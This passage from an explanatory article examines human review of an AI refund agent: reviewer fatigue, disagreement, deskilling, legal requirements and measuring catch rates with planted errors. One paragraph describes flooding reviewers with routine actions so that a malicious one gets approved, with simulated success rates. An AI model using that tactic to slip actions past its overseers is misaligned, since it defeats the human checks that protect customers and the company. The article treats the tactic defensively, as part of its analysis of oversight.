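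In each row, a larger number of dangerous actions get through when reviewers check everything than when they check about two-thirds. This result comes from a model, and Turan chose its fatigue curve instead of measuring it in people. Because the modelled reviewers get steadily worse, giving them less to do will naturally improve the results.

The model also leaves out the simplest remedy, sharing the work. Over 20 working days, the retailer's 2,000 monthly reviews come to 100 a day. According to the curve, one employee with a capacity of 50 who did them all would catch about 76% of errors on average and miss about 24 of the month's 100, while two employees doing 50 reviews each would miss none. Real employees miss some errors even when fresh, but the retailer should still add a second reviewer, or let some refunds wait until morning, before it decides to pay doubtful refunds unchecked.

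An attacker could exploit fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many routine ones. In another of Turan's simulations, a cautious system sent 88% of routine actions to a reviewer with a capacity of 25. After 50 routine actions, the malicious one had a 40% chance of approval. When the system sent only 26% of routine actions to the reviewer, the attack failed until there were about 100 routine actions. A fraudster could similarly file dozens of small claims before a large one. The retailer can limit the damage by keeping bank account changes in a separate queue, so that a flood of small refunds doesn't tire the employee who handles those changes.

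#### Do reviewers agree?

Even alert reviewers can disagree about what is safe. Turan measured agreement on the same 125 actions with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when reviewers agree no more than expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.52, which is usually called moderate agreement.

The three reviewers were language models playing a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict character, so the figure isn't evidence of how often people agree. The pragmatic character called 87 actions safe and the cautious one only 45, a large but unsurprising difference given that the characters were written to differ. The airline investigators in the earlier study are better evidence that trained people disagree about risk.

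A catch rate is harder to interpret when reviewers disagree. If one employee refuses a refund for a coat returned a day late and another pays it, neither has necessarily missed an error, because the policy may not cover late deliveries. The retailer could have two employees decide the same 50 cases separately each quarter. If they often disagree, it should rewrite the policy before blaming either of them.

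### Losing the skill to review

Reviewers may get worse over months as well as during a shift. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that operators get less practice as a machine takes over more of their job, and so are least prepared when they have to step in. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) connects this irony with AI agents.

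Under the retailer's routing rule, the agent would handle the ordinary refunds, and employees would see mostly strange ones. A new employee who has never processed 500 normal claims may not recognise an abnormal one. In TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, the industry analyst Fern Halper describes the same problem in call centres.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend training people to notice their own fatigue, rotating them between tasks and preserving their practical skills. Their position paper doesn't test these measures on agents. The retailer could still give each employee a few ordinary claims a week to decide without the agent, which would keep them in practice and show how accurate they are alone.

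### What the law requires of a reviewer

Article 22 of the GDPR protects people against fully automated decisions, which gives organisations a reason to involve a person. That person must have some real influence over the decision, because the protection would do very little if a company could avoid it by having an employee click "approve" on every output.

The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a related way around the rule in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The agency calculated a score, and a separate company decided whether to lend. The court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it, even though the lender formally makes the final decision.

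The same reasoning could apply to the retailer if it let customers pay in instalments and bought credit scores from a supplier. If its employees refused nearly everyone below a certain score, their involvement would be a weak defence. As with the American "principal basis" test, the retailer would need records showing that employees regularly decided against the score.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which addresses automation bias directly, requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems. According to Mitchell and colleagues, overseers must be able to monitor for anomalies, stay alert to overreliance, interpret outputs, and disregard, override or reverse them. The retailer's agent probably isn't in the high-risk class, but the list usefully describes what any reviewer needs.

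Neither law sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. A company could warn its reviewers about automation bias, give them an override button and still not know whether those reviewers ever stop an error. Warnings alone are unlikely to be enough, since people in Green and Chen's experiment couldn't tell how well they were doing.

#### Can oversight rules make things worse?

Ben Green, who ran the pretrial experiments with Chen, has argued that rules requiring human oversight can legitimise flawed systems. An organisation might hesitate to use software that is often wrong, but go ahead because a person will check each result. If the person can't check reliably, the rule has helped to bring a bad system into use. For example, police checks of facial recognition matches didn't prevent the wrongful arrest of Alvi Choudhury.

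Organisations can respond by designing review well and measuring whether it works. Wei You Pan, for example, proposes examining whether each checkpoint changes outcomes, although he accepts in The Business Times that some may be worth keeping for audit or accountability even if people rarely intervene. Reviewers also need the authority to object. Dan Leiva, an adviser quoted by TechTarget, says nobody will stop a decision unless they can do so without being penalised.

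This reply works only for organisations that take the measurements and act on them. If the retailer learns that employees catch 20% of wrong refunds and changes nothing, Green's objection applies in full. The safest course is to test the reviewers before launch and set the agent's permissions based on the share of errors they catch.

### How to measure review

The override rate, the share of cases in which reviewers change or refuse the output, is the easiest figure to collect, but it can be misleading. Suppose employees catch 70 of the 100 errors in the retailer's queue and also refuse 38 (2%) of the 1,900 correct cases. They have overridden 108 cases, or 5.4%, which looks almost ideal when 5% of cases are wrong, but they have missed 30 errors. An employee who refused 108 cases at random would have the same override rate and catch about five errors.

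The rate is still useful as a warning. If an employee approves 400 cases in a row from a queue where one case in 20 is usually wrong, a manager should find out why. The agent may have improved, or the employee may have stopped reading the cases.

Time per case is also a limited measure of how carefully employees review. An employee who approves a damage claim in six seconds can't have studied three photos, but one who takes four minutes may have been answering the phone. The software could also record whether the employee opened the photos and the order. Managers should avoid speed targets, because the easiest way for employees to meet them is to check less.

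The retailer could measure the catch rate directly by adding 100 invented wrong cases to the 2,000 real ones each month, which would take five hours of staff time. If employees catch 70 of the 100, the true catch rate is probably between 60% and 79%. If they catch 14 of only 20 invented cases, it could be from about 46% to 88%, so a small test can't distinguish fairly good reviewers from poor ones.

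The planted cases have to resemble the agent's real mistakes. A refund of $1 million would be too obvious to show whether employees catch those mistakes. The retailer could use errors it found too late in earlier months, such as a refund for the wrong order or a payment to an old account. It must also make sure that the software cancels any planted payment that an employee approves. Employees should know that the tests happen, and managers should use the results to improve the process. If managers punish each miss, employees may protect themselves by refusing anything unusual.

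The retailer can also use the results to limit how many cases each employee reviews in a day. Suppose employees catch 80% of planted errors in their first 40 reviews of the day and 55% after that. The retailer could move them to other work after 40 reviews, and the month's 2,000 cases would then take 50 two-hour shifts.

Human review costs enough to justify this effort. The high estimate of oversight costs that Pan cites comes from McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off*, which puts model tokens at 20 to 25% of a banking service agent's variable running costs. These estimates exclude fixed costs such as infrastructure, and McKinsey doesn't explain how it made them. McKinsey expects experts to review 10 to 20% of cases when a bank uses agents to sign up new customers, and it advises companies to reduce exceptions and simplify the remaining reviews.

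That advice can improve safety as well as lower costs. Suppose the retailer adds a software check that compares each refund with the original order and corrects 60 of the queue's 100 errors before an employee sees them. If employees catch 70% of the other 40, 12 errors get through. Training employees to catch 85% of the original 100 would leave 15. But the errors left after the software check may be harder to spot, so the retailer would have to plant new errors and measure the catch rate again.
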